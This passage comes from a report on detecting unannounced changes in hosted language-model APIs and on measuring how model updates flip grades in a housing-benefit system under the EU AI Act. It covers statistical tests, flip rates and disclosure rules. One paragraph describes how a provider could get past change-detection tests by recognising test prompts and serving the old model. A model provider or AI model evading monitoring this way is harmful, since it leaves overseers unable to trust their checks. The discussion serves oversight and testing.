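B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking, gets similar sensitivity from text alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", which are prompts for which the model has two equally likely first tokens. A tiny change to the model is enough to make one of those tokens more likely than the other.

Lowering the temperature amplifies this effect. A model gives every token a score, z, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens both have a score of 5.00, so each has a probability of 50%, and an update changes the scores to 5.01 and 4.99. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 50.5% and 49.5%, a change that is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.005, they become 98% and 2%. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature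 approaches zero, the signal from a tied prompt grows without limit relative to the noise for almost any small change, whereas the signal from a prompt with a single most likely token vanishes.

The vendor sends many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. For most endpoints, this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. The vendor then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later test needs only three replies per prompt. If a prompt that used to produce two answers now produces only one, the model has probably changed.

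Three replies to one prompt are not enough to detect a change, because all three will match a quarter of the time even if the tie still exists, as with three coin tosses. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests that cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

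Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs at 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. B3IT fails when a model reasons before answering and the API hides the reasoning, because the tester cannot see the first token. It also depends on the temperature setting. Anthropic's current API and Google's newer models no longer accept that setting, so the housing vendor could not use B3IT on them as designed. The test would be much less sensitive at a model's normal temperature.

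### Linguistic features and fixed prompts

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, have a model write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measure features of each text, such as its length, share of long words and emotional tone. They compare the old and new distributions of a feature with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. For text length, this gap is the largest difference between the old and new shares of texts under any given length.

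With 22,000 texts per sample, the method could detect a rise of four or five percentage points in the share of texts from a second model, but not a rise of one point. Five comparisons of a model with itself produced no false alarms. The five OpenAI models in the study were already old, and the company had retired four of them. Generating one sample of that size would cost very roughly $30 to $75 at GPT-4.1 prices, hundreds of times the annual cost of tracking log-probabilities. The method's advantage is that people can understand its results: the vendor learns more from a finding that replies have become longer and more cheerful than from a shift in the log-probabilities after the letter "x".

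*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring service that uses the same prompts for every model. The service makes 800 short requests and converts the first token of each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar tokens. Together these vectors form a fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the service calculates their energy distance, which, like MMD, weighs the differences between the samples against the differences within each one. It adds up the evidence over successive fingerprints and, after confirming a change, uses the latest fingerprint as the new reference.

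In controlled trials, the service detected a switch to a new model family, a new version, different software or 8-bit numbers at the next fingerprint. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. The service raised no false alarms, though the trials covered only a handful of changes. If each request used ten input and ten output tokens, a fingerprint would cost about 12 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, or $175 a year for four a day.

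### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | Requests per test | Small changes it detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | About 250 | Lower precision, one pass of fine-tuning | Set by the user |
| Behavioural shift auditing | Text and a scoring function | Hundreds to thousands | Partial loss of safety training | Below 5%, even with repeated looks |
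| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and a local copy | 100, plus 10,000 local replies | 4-bit numbers, hidden instructions | 6 to 9% on another type of chip, with a 5% target |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10 | One step of fine-tuning | Set by the user |
| B3IT | Text at temperature zero | 15 | One step of fine-tuning | 25% for one prompt, far lower for five |
| Linguistic features | Text | Thousands | A shift of 4 to 5 points in a mixture of two models | None in five comparisons |
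| Fixed-prompt fingerprints | Text | 800 | Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 tests | None in the trials |

If the API offers log-probabilities, the vendor should probably track them. If it doesn't, B3IT is the cheapest test when the temperature can be set to zero, and fixed prompts are the most practical when it can't. Model Equality Testing costs more, but the vendor can run it on invented housing applications, so the result is more informative about the actual task.

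### What researchers found at commercial interfaces

Three of these research teams applied their tests to dozens of commercial endpoints.

| Source | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints for Llama models, summer 2024 | 11 differed from the weights Meta had published |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log-probabilities | 189 endpoints, hourly for more than four months in 2025 | 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints |
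| Chauvin and colleagues, B3IT | 53 endpoints, daily for 23 days around January 2026 | Lasting changes at 8 endpoints |

In the Llama study, every endpoint from the search company Perplexity failed. One of Perplexity's models differed from Meta's original about as much as an entirely different model would. All endpoints from Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, but according to the paper, the company did not learn of the study before publication.

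The log-probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and the B3IT study found about 2.4. The rates may differ because of the choice of endpoints, the thresholds or chance, as the B3IT figure rests on only eight cases. Neither figure is a good forecast for the housing vendor if the vendor uses a leading closed model, because 34 of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study affected open-weight models on rented machines. Chauvin and colleagues asked four hosts about earlier changes. Two did not reply and two would not share details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

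The results for OpenAI are more reassuring. The log-probability study tracked 19 OpenAI endpoints, including the pinned version gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for a combined 6.9 years and found no changes. Because the observation period was so short, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The study also counted only very large jumps, so smaller serving changes could have gone unrecorded. The ten companies it covered did not include Anthropic or Google.

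At some hosts, requesting a model by its precise version name did not guarantee getting that model. One of the eight changes in the B3IT study matches Together AI's public changelog, which shows that from 29 January 2026 the company sent requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many weights. Two changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other hosts may have had a similar cause.

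*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a study of how models answer moral questions, also measured a shift under a pinned Claude name from the 4.6 generation, although it reports that Anthropic's documentation says the company does not update "the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of repeated runs, but in the later configuration it did so every time. One component of its bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, so an average could have hidden the shift. The study attributes the shift to how Anthropic ran the model, not to its weights. This is one case from one study, but it shows how a change in the way a model is run could alter the housing system's grades even if the vendor had pinned the name correctly.

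Changes to the model behind an alias are expected, but they can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) mentions a study that tested GPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. In the second test, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Why the provider's own labels don't settle it

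The vendor could try to detect changes without statistics by reading the labels that come with each reply. OpenAI has offered a label called system_fingerprint, which it says identifies the configuration that produced the reply. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these labels for six model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings each time.

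The pinned version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 different labels, and the most common one appeared in only 10% of replies. Even the model name with the fewest labels returned 37. A vendor that treated every new label as a change would get constant alarms. The labels describe the system that runs the model, and most differences in that system may have little effect on the replies. Log-probability tracking found no change in the output of the same pinned version in the second half of 2025, though the two studies cover different months. OpenAI now describes the label as deprecated, and its newer interface doesn't include it.

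### False alarms

Even with every setting fixed, an unchanged model's replies vary. The number of requests a server handles together slightly affects the rounding, so the same prompt can produce different probabilities at busy and quiet times. When Zhu and colleagues moved a model from one type of graphics chip to another, their test flagged a difference in 6 to 9% of trials, although they had set the false-alarm rate at 5%. The vendor should therefore collect its trusted sample over several days and at different hours, so that it is less likely to mistake a change in server load for a change in the model.

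Kaplan recommends a null test, in which the vendor compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and any difference that remains is noise. He also argues that a report of "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed.

Testing more often also produces more false alarms. A daily test with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises between three and four false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 97%. An hourly test at the same rate would raise about 88. If the model changes 0.86 times a year, as in the log-probability study, then even a daily test that never missed a change would have about four false alarms out of every five, and staff would soon learn to ignore them all.

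*Who Drifted* (2026) applied a standard 5% test after every new observation, without correction, to data in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A betting test like that of Richter and colleagues kept false alarms at the chosen level. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that with any such method, reducing false alarms delays detection, because stronger evidence takes longer to collect.

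The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with fresh replies after each alarm. If the two tests were independent, both would give a false alarm only about once in 27 years. Tests that use the same trusted sample are not fully independent, so that sample should be large. Requiring two alarms also reduces the power to detect a real change. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a change, the chance that both do is 64%, although the vendor has another chance to detect a lasting change the next day. In the B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the model had behaved one way for at least four days and then another way for at least four days.

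### Changes that matter and changes that don't

A detected change may have no effect on housing applications. One step of fine-tuning is enough to trigger the most sensitive tests, but it might not alter any grades. Gao and colleagues compared MMD with accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate relationship. Extreme sensitivity can even be a drawback. *KBF* (2026), which presents a rival method based on what a model does and doesn't know, argues that comparing an endpoint with its own past works poorly at resellers that frequently change the machines behind it. For example, in November 2025, nearly every fingerprint that Leshin and colleagues took of DeepInfra's version of the model Kimi K2 counted as a change, whereas the same model from its developer, Moonshot, was perfectly stable.

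The opposite error, missing a change that matters, is more serious. A new filter that blocks applications describing domestic violence would not affect a prompt consisting of the letter "x", so log-probability tracking could show no change for months. The vendor can reduce this risk by also testing with invented applications that cover unusual situations, such as domestic violence, a disability or documents in another language. It should not use real applications, because that would repeatedly send applicants' personal data to the model provider.

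Tests can also miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing error in 2025 affected 0.8% of requests, a sample of 250 replies would have contained about two from the wrong servers.

A test should use the same settings as the real system. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, some of it harmful, and tested it with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, its answers showed no shift until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A vendor that tested the model with reasoning on but graded applications with it off could miss such a change. Kaplan also found that the change was concentrated in certain kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have hidden it.

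A model provider that wanted to deceive its customers could get past any of these tests by recognising the test prompts and answering them with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss an alternative in which the provider runs the model in secure hardware that signs each reply together with a record of the exact configuration. This would prove which configuration had answered, but the provider would have to agree to it, and the infrastructure doesn't yet exist at commercial scale. Deception is probably the smaller worry for the housing vendor, since a provider has little reason to hide a routine update from one customer's tests.

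After an alarm, the vendor still has to ask the provider for the cause, but it can give the date of the change and attach the replies from before and after. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitoring service flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

### Does the AI Act require these tests?

The Act doesn't mention change-detection tests, and a shift in a model's word probabilities doesn't breach any requirement. A vendor could argue that checked applications, appeals and overruled grades are enough for the monitoring that Article 72 requires.

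There is a reasonable argument, however, that vendors should run outside tests. Monitoring has to be proportionate to the risks, and Article 17 requires the vendor's quality management system to include test and validation procedures after development and to state how often they take place. An unannounced change is an obvious risk for a system built on another company's model. Evidence from real applications can take 18 months to reveal a fall in accuracy of three percentage points, while an outside test can reveal a replaced model within a day for a few dollars a year. A vendor that knew this and ran no such test would struggle to explain why its monitoring was proportionate.

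Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the Act treats an audit as informative until someone declares a change. This fairly describes the conformity assessment, which has no expiry date for a housing system, but they overlook the duty to monitor. The better reading is that the Act requires the vendor to look for a loss of performance but lets it choose the method. In its coming guidance on monitoring plans, the Commission could, for example, recommend a regular outside test for every system that depends on a hosted model.

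Even if the vendor has no duty to test the model, stored replies and a statistical test would be better evidence than a suspicion if it complains to the AI Office or has to show an authority that it was not negligent. But a positive test result alone does not establish a substantial modification, because that depends on how the change affects the grades.

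## Measuring what an update does to the system's decisions

To measure how a new model version changes its grades, the housing vendor needs a reference set, which is a fixed set of applications whose correct grades it knows. It can then run the old and new versions on this set and compare the results. An application is a flip if the two versions give it different grades. Average accuracy hides many flips, because improvements on some applications cancel out new mistakes on others.

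### How GPT-4 changed in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

All 500 numbers in that test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor also tested 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was composite. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had become less capable. They also objected to the programming test, which failed any reply with extra text around the program and never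 checked whether the program was correct.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with small factors, while many of the numbers in the revised test were even and so easy to recognize as composite. The June version also stopped reasoning step by step, although the prompt asked it to, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four.

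The housing vendor could make the same mistake as the first edition by using a reference set that contained only eligible applicants. A model that graded everybody "likely" would then score 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between behaviour and ability wouldn't help an applicant much, because although a better prompt might restore the old accuracy, the grades would stay wrong until somebody wrote it.

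Deciding whether an online comment is toxic is closer to grading applications. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested four prompts for this task on five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and treated every pair of versions as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update, and 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. In a set of 174 discussions among programmers, 90% of the new mistakes concerned toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. One update lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points with the simplest prompt but raised it with a prompt that included two examples, so the vendor may have to rewrite its instructions for each new version.

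### Flips in recent updates

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 public test questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

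| Update | Test | Change in average accuracy (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
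| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Each update improved the answers to some questions and worsened the answers to others, whether the average score rose or fell. Xu and Wu chose tests on which these models still had room to improve or decline, so the shares of questions with better or worse answers would probably be lower for a system that is already right 90% of the time.

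*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) reports an experiment in which models graded how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Like the model in the housing system, they applied written criteria to a document. The researchers kept the prompts the same and changed only the model. With a simple prompt, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini turned 28.0% of grades from right to wrong, and accuracy on one of the two test collections fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct grades, but its accuracy figures are consistent only with a share of all grades.

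The move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google imposed on its API customers in October 2026, had a much smaller effect. It turned 2.3% of grades from right to wrong, while accuracy rose by 1.6 points on one collection and fell by 0.4 on the other. At that rate, the housing office would get 23 new mistakes per 1,000 applications, and probably a similar number of corrections.

Yu and colleagues tested a second method, a checklist, in which the model answers a fixed list of questions about each passage. The checklist did not consistently make the grades more stable. It raised the share of new mistakes between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash from 4.8% to 11.5%, but cut the share between the two OpenAI models from 28.0% to 11.5%.

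They also used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the Gemini Flash models' new mistakes, and checked 50 of the classifications by hand. With the simple prompt, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one detail. With the checklist, it was applying too strict a threshold, and in 18.3% of cases the model's reasoning was correct but its grade contradicted it. A model may not be the best choice for classifying its own family's mistakes, but the vendor could look for the same faults. For instance, a stricter model might grade an application "unclear" because one payslip has no date.

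Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several signals for predicting which answers would become wrong after an update. Across six updates of open-weight models, no signal worked for every task and update. Low confidence in the old model predicted the new mistakes fairly well on multiple-choice questions but poorly on programming tasks. The vendor therefore can't save work by looking for flipped decisions only among applications where the old version had low confidence.

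### Counting flips with McNemar's test

Suppose the vendor runs both versions on a reference set of 1,000 housing applications and gets these invented results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 840 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 70 |

The old version graded 900 applications correctly and the new one 870, so accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87%. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, shows whether the fall could be chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend it for comparing language models. It uses only the cases that one version got right and the other got wrong:

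χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of applications that only the old version got right, and c is the number that only the new version got right. The other 910 applications add equally to both versions' scores, so they don't affect the difference between them. If the two versions are equally accurate, each of the remaining 90 applications is equally likely to favour either one. The result is (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10, which gives a p-value of about 0.002, meaning that an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance in only about 2 of 1,000 such tests.

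Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact, one-sided form of the test, because the question is usually whether the new version is worse. Its p-value here is the probability of at least 60 heads in 90 fair coin tosses, about 0.001.

Using the same applications for both versions makes the test much more sensitive. The vendor would need about 1,770 checked cases in each period to detect this fall reliably if it used separate samples from before and after the change. A single reference set of about 780 applications would be enough if the versions disagreed as often as they do here.

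Now suppose 60 applications go from right to wrong and 60 go from wrong to right. Accuracy stays at 90%, and McNemar's test gives 0 / 120 = 0, which is no evidence of a difference in accuracy. Yet 120 applicants get a different grade. Some of the 40 applications that both versions got wrong may also have changed, for example from a wrong "likely" to a wrong "unclear".

The vendor should therefore report the flips next to the test result. Sheng and Lu use the negative flip rate, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. Here it is 60 / 900, or 6.7%. A high rate means the new version makes different mistakes, which the city's caseworkers may not be used to catching. It is not always a reason to keep the old version, since 60 other applicants now get the right grade.

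### Results by group

The flips may not be spread evenly. Suppose the 1,000 applications include 200 from self-employed people, and the 120 flips divide as follows:

| Applicants | Applications | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 800 | 30 | 50 | 93% | 95.5% |
| Self-employed | 200 | 30 | 10 | 78% | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 90% | 90% |

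For the self-employed, McNemar's test gives (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10, the same strong result as in the first example, although overall accuracy has not changed. Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar cases in this way, with a threshold for each group. Single answers change too often to serve as tests, and an overall average is too coarse to show a developer what went wrong.

An update's effect on small groups is still hard to measure. If the set contains 50 applications from disabled people, and eight go from right to wrong while two go from wrong to right, accuracy for this group falls by 12 percentage points. The exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, so the fall could be due to chance. The vendor can add more old applications from such groups to the set, then weight the results so that overall accuracy still reflects the city's mix of applicants. It should also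 choose the groups in advance and keep them few, because every extra test increases the chance of a false alarm.

### Separating flips from randomness

Kübler and colleagues point out that some flips occur even when the model has not changed. The vendor should therefore first run the old version twice on the reference set. If those two runs differ on 40 applications, and the old and new versions differ on 120, perhaps a third of the 120 flips are noise.

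A single run of each version is enough for McNemar's test, which concerns the whole set, but it can't show which applications have really changed. Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 runs per question at random to see what a single run would have shown. The sampled runs showed 175 changes from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were reliable losses. They showed no change on 105 of the 202 questions where the new version had become reliably worse.

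*Beyond the Mean* (2026), an earlier study of smaller open-weight models, ran 2,000 questions ten times each. A quarter of the questions were about law. According to Xu and Wu's summary, single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

The housing vendor can afford to repeat the test. At the invented price used earlier, €30 per 1,000 applications, ten runs of each version cost €600. The vendor can then score each application by how many of the ten runs each version got right. If an application's score falls from ten to two after the update, the system has almost certainly got worse at handling it, but a fall from six to five could easily be chance.

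### Setting the limits beforehand

Before the test, a vendor should record the limits, the number of runs and the groups it will compare in the change plan in its technical documentation. If it sees the results first, it may be tempted to choose limits that the new version meets.

"No significant difference" is a poor limit, because almost any model passes if the reference set is small enough. It would be better to require evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than, say, two percentage points. In the example with 60 flips in each direction, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −2.1 to +2.1 points, so the new version would narrowly fail even though its measured accuracy is the same. With 4,000 applications and the same share of flips, the interval would shrink to about ±1.1 points, and the version would pass.

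The plan also needs a rule for scoring badly formatted replies. Xu and Wu found that accuracy at following instructions fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when they ignored small formatting differences. If the housing software accepts only the single word "likely", a reply such as "Likely, all documents present" gives the caseworker no grade, so the test should count it as wrong. The vendor may be able to fix such failures by changing a few lines of its own code.

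The vendor needs applications outside the reference set to use when it rewrites its instructions to the model. If it tries 20 wordings on the reference set and keeps the best one, the score will overstate the system's performance on new applications.

### Running both versions before a retirement

The comparison is easiest while both versions are still available, but many developers wait too long. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, which checks that an update has not broken anything. Many of these open-source projects may have had few users, so a vendor with legal duties should do better. Developers tended to move earlier when they had longer notice.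 Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of the moves away from its models came after the shutdown date, compared with 13% of the moves away from an OpenAI service with a year's notice.

Kim also found that about 8% of the genuine moves involved a silent failure. After the retirement, one application that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. The housing vendor's software could fail similarly if it returned "unclear" whenever the model didn't reply. Caseworkers would see a valid grade on every file and might take days to suspect a fault.

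With 60 days' notice, the vendor could spend the first two weeks on the reference set and then run both versions on incoming applications for a month. This would be less risky than a live trial because caseworkers would see only the old version's grades, but the vendor would still need a legal basis for sending each file to a second model.

This kind of trial needs little checking. If the versions disagree on 120 of the month's 1,000 applications, a reviewer needs to check only those 120, because the rest can't affect McNemar's test. At half an hour each, this takes 60 hours instead of 500. The reviewer shouldn't know which version gave which grade. The result shows which version is more accurate and by how much, but not how accurate either one is, because both may be wrong on applications where they agree.

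### What disappears with the old version

Once the old version is gone, the vendor can compare the new one only with replies it has saved. Xu and Wu published all 135,000 model responses from their study so that others can score them again without calling the models. The vendor should likewise save every reply from at least ten runs of the reference set, with the date, settings and model name. A vendor using gemini-3.7-flash would have needed such an archive when Google rerouted that name.

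Saved replies cover only the cases the vendor ran before the old version was retired. If the vendor learns in June that the new version handles subtenants badly, and its saved set contains no subtenants, it can't find out whether the old version was any better. It also can't send doubtful cases back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of cases, but the old version also got some of those wrong, and only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Losing this option hurts the vendor less than failing to save enough replies.

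### Who can build a reference set

The city is best placed to build the set because it has the files, the decisions and the appeals. But it should not treat past decisions as the correct grades, because they include mistakes that caseworkers accepted from the old version, so a better new version could look worse than the old one. An experienced reviewer should grade each application from scratch. This takes about 500 hours for 1,000 applications, and several cities with the same benefit rules could share the work.

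Housing files contain medical details, debts and family conflicts, so the city may be unable to give them to the vendor. It could instead keep the files, run the vendor's software on them and report only the counts for each group. The text would still pass through the model provider's servers, as it does for a real application, so the city should first remove names and other identifying details. A police force or asylum authority may have to do all of this itself, because its files are even more sensitive. Invented applications avoid the privacy problem but are probably tidier than real ones, which may include a photo of a payslip with a thumb covering the total.

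Reviewers have more to judge when a system writes text instead of choosing a grade. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced the model in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million interactions a month. The team scored answers automatically and used a limited number of human judgements to correct those scores statistically. The same approach could work for a court research tool. But if another language model does the scoring, its version must stay fixed too, because Yu and colleagues' results show that updating a model used as a judge can change the standards it applies.

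### When a reference set wears out

A test set built in 2027 will contain outdated answers as soon as the income limits change. The vendor must then replace the affected applications or have them marked again. The vendor should also add recent applications every year, while keeping a core set unchanged for comparison with earlier versions.

Test sets can also become too easy. When Xu and Wu screened public tests for their study, only two of 30 sampled questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, could still reveal a change between the GPT-5 versions. The models got nearly all the others right every time or wrong every time. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip, which let them cut MMLU-Pro by almost half. The housing vendor should be more cautious about removing cases, because it also needs the easy applications to measure the 90% it has declared,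 and easy cases can flip. In 63.8% of the new mistakes that Ma and colleagues found, the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs.

A reference set becomes misleading if its cases and answers enter a model's training data, because the new version may have memorized the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor list this problem, called contamination, among three hard problems in evaluating language models. Confidential housing files are safer than public tests, as long as the contract forbids the model provider to train on them. A court tool is more exposed, because the published judgments in its reference set may be in a newer model's training data. Its vendor could test with judgments published after the model's training ended, but would need new ones for each version.

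### What caseworkers need to know about an update

Suppose two families with nearly identical files apply in March and May, and the system grades one "likely" and the other "unclear" because the vendor switched models in between. The caseworker can't tell why the grades differ. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this update opacity, meaning that even an expert cannot tell why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

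The problem is worst for experienced users, who have learned when to trust the system. A caseworker may always check the second page of a payslip because she knows the old version often missed it. If the new version reads payslips well but makes mistakes about sublets, her habit no longer helps. Hatherley cites experiments from 2019 in which updates disrupted such knowledge, and people and software together performed worse until users adjusted.

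A more accurate model can therefore lead to worse decisions for a while. In the housing office, caseworkers catch 60 of the old version's 100 wrong grades a month, so 40 get through. If a new version gives 90 wrong grades a month but caseworkers catch only half, 45 get through.

One objection is that this is a double standard, because human experts also change their minds and official guidelines change without every user knowing why. Hatherley replies that a colleague can explain why her advice has changed, that small updates can alter a model's answers drastically, and that one model affects far more decisions than one expert. The first reply may still hold for language models, even though they can give reasons when asked, because those reasons may not explain the grade, as when Yu and colleagues' models contradicted their own reasoning.

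Hatherley discusses several remedies. Explanations could compare the two versions directly, but they would only approximate the real reasons and might make users overconfident. Developers could issue "update cards" describing what has changed, though these take time to read. Developers could also aim for a high compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one also gets right. In the housing example, this is 840 / 900, or 93.3%. The vendor can't train the model to raise this score, but can use the score to choose between two equally accurate replacements.

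Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose a rule for deciding which updates to disclose. It covers updates that stay within what the conformity assessment allows, since larger changes need a stronger response than a notice. The provider chooses in advance what to measure, such as accuracy and results for each group, and tells users about an update if

Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε

Here m₀ is the list of measurements when the system went into use, mᵢ is the same list after update i, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is the threshold. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose accuracy rises from 93% to 94% for employees and falls from 78% to 74% for the self-employed, while the share of "unclear" grades rises from 20% to 24%. The distance is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 percentage points. If the threshold is 5, the vendor has to tell the caseworkers, even though overall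 accuracy is still 90%.

The rule spares caseworkers a notice about every trivial update, but it needs two additions. First, the vendor should include the flip rate in the distance, because two versions can have identical measurements and still disagree on 120 applications. Second, the vendor should compare each update with the previous version as well as the original. If a third version behaves like the original, the distance between them is small, but caseworkers have got used to the second version.

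Ferrario and Hatherley recommend giving different people different amounts of detail. In the housing office, this could look as follows:

| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | A short notice next to the grade: "New model since 3 May. Check income carefully if the applicant is self-employed." |
| Managers | A one-page summary of flips by group, changes in the share of each grade, and the likely effect on workload |
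| Auditors | Version names, full test results, the limits set beforehand, and the reason for the update |

They also want users to acknowledge the notice, so that there is a record of who knew about the change. In their hypothetical hospital example, a doctor makes a wrong triage decision four days after an update that nobody had told him about. A record of acknowledgement would have shown whether he knew, but such records could also make it easy to blame a caseworker who clicked "OK" with 30 files waiting. The office should give her time to look at a few flipped applications before the switch, because she would probably learn more from them than from the notice.
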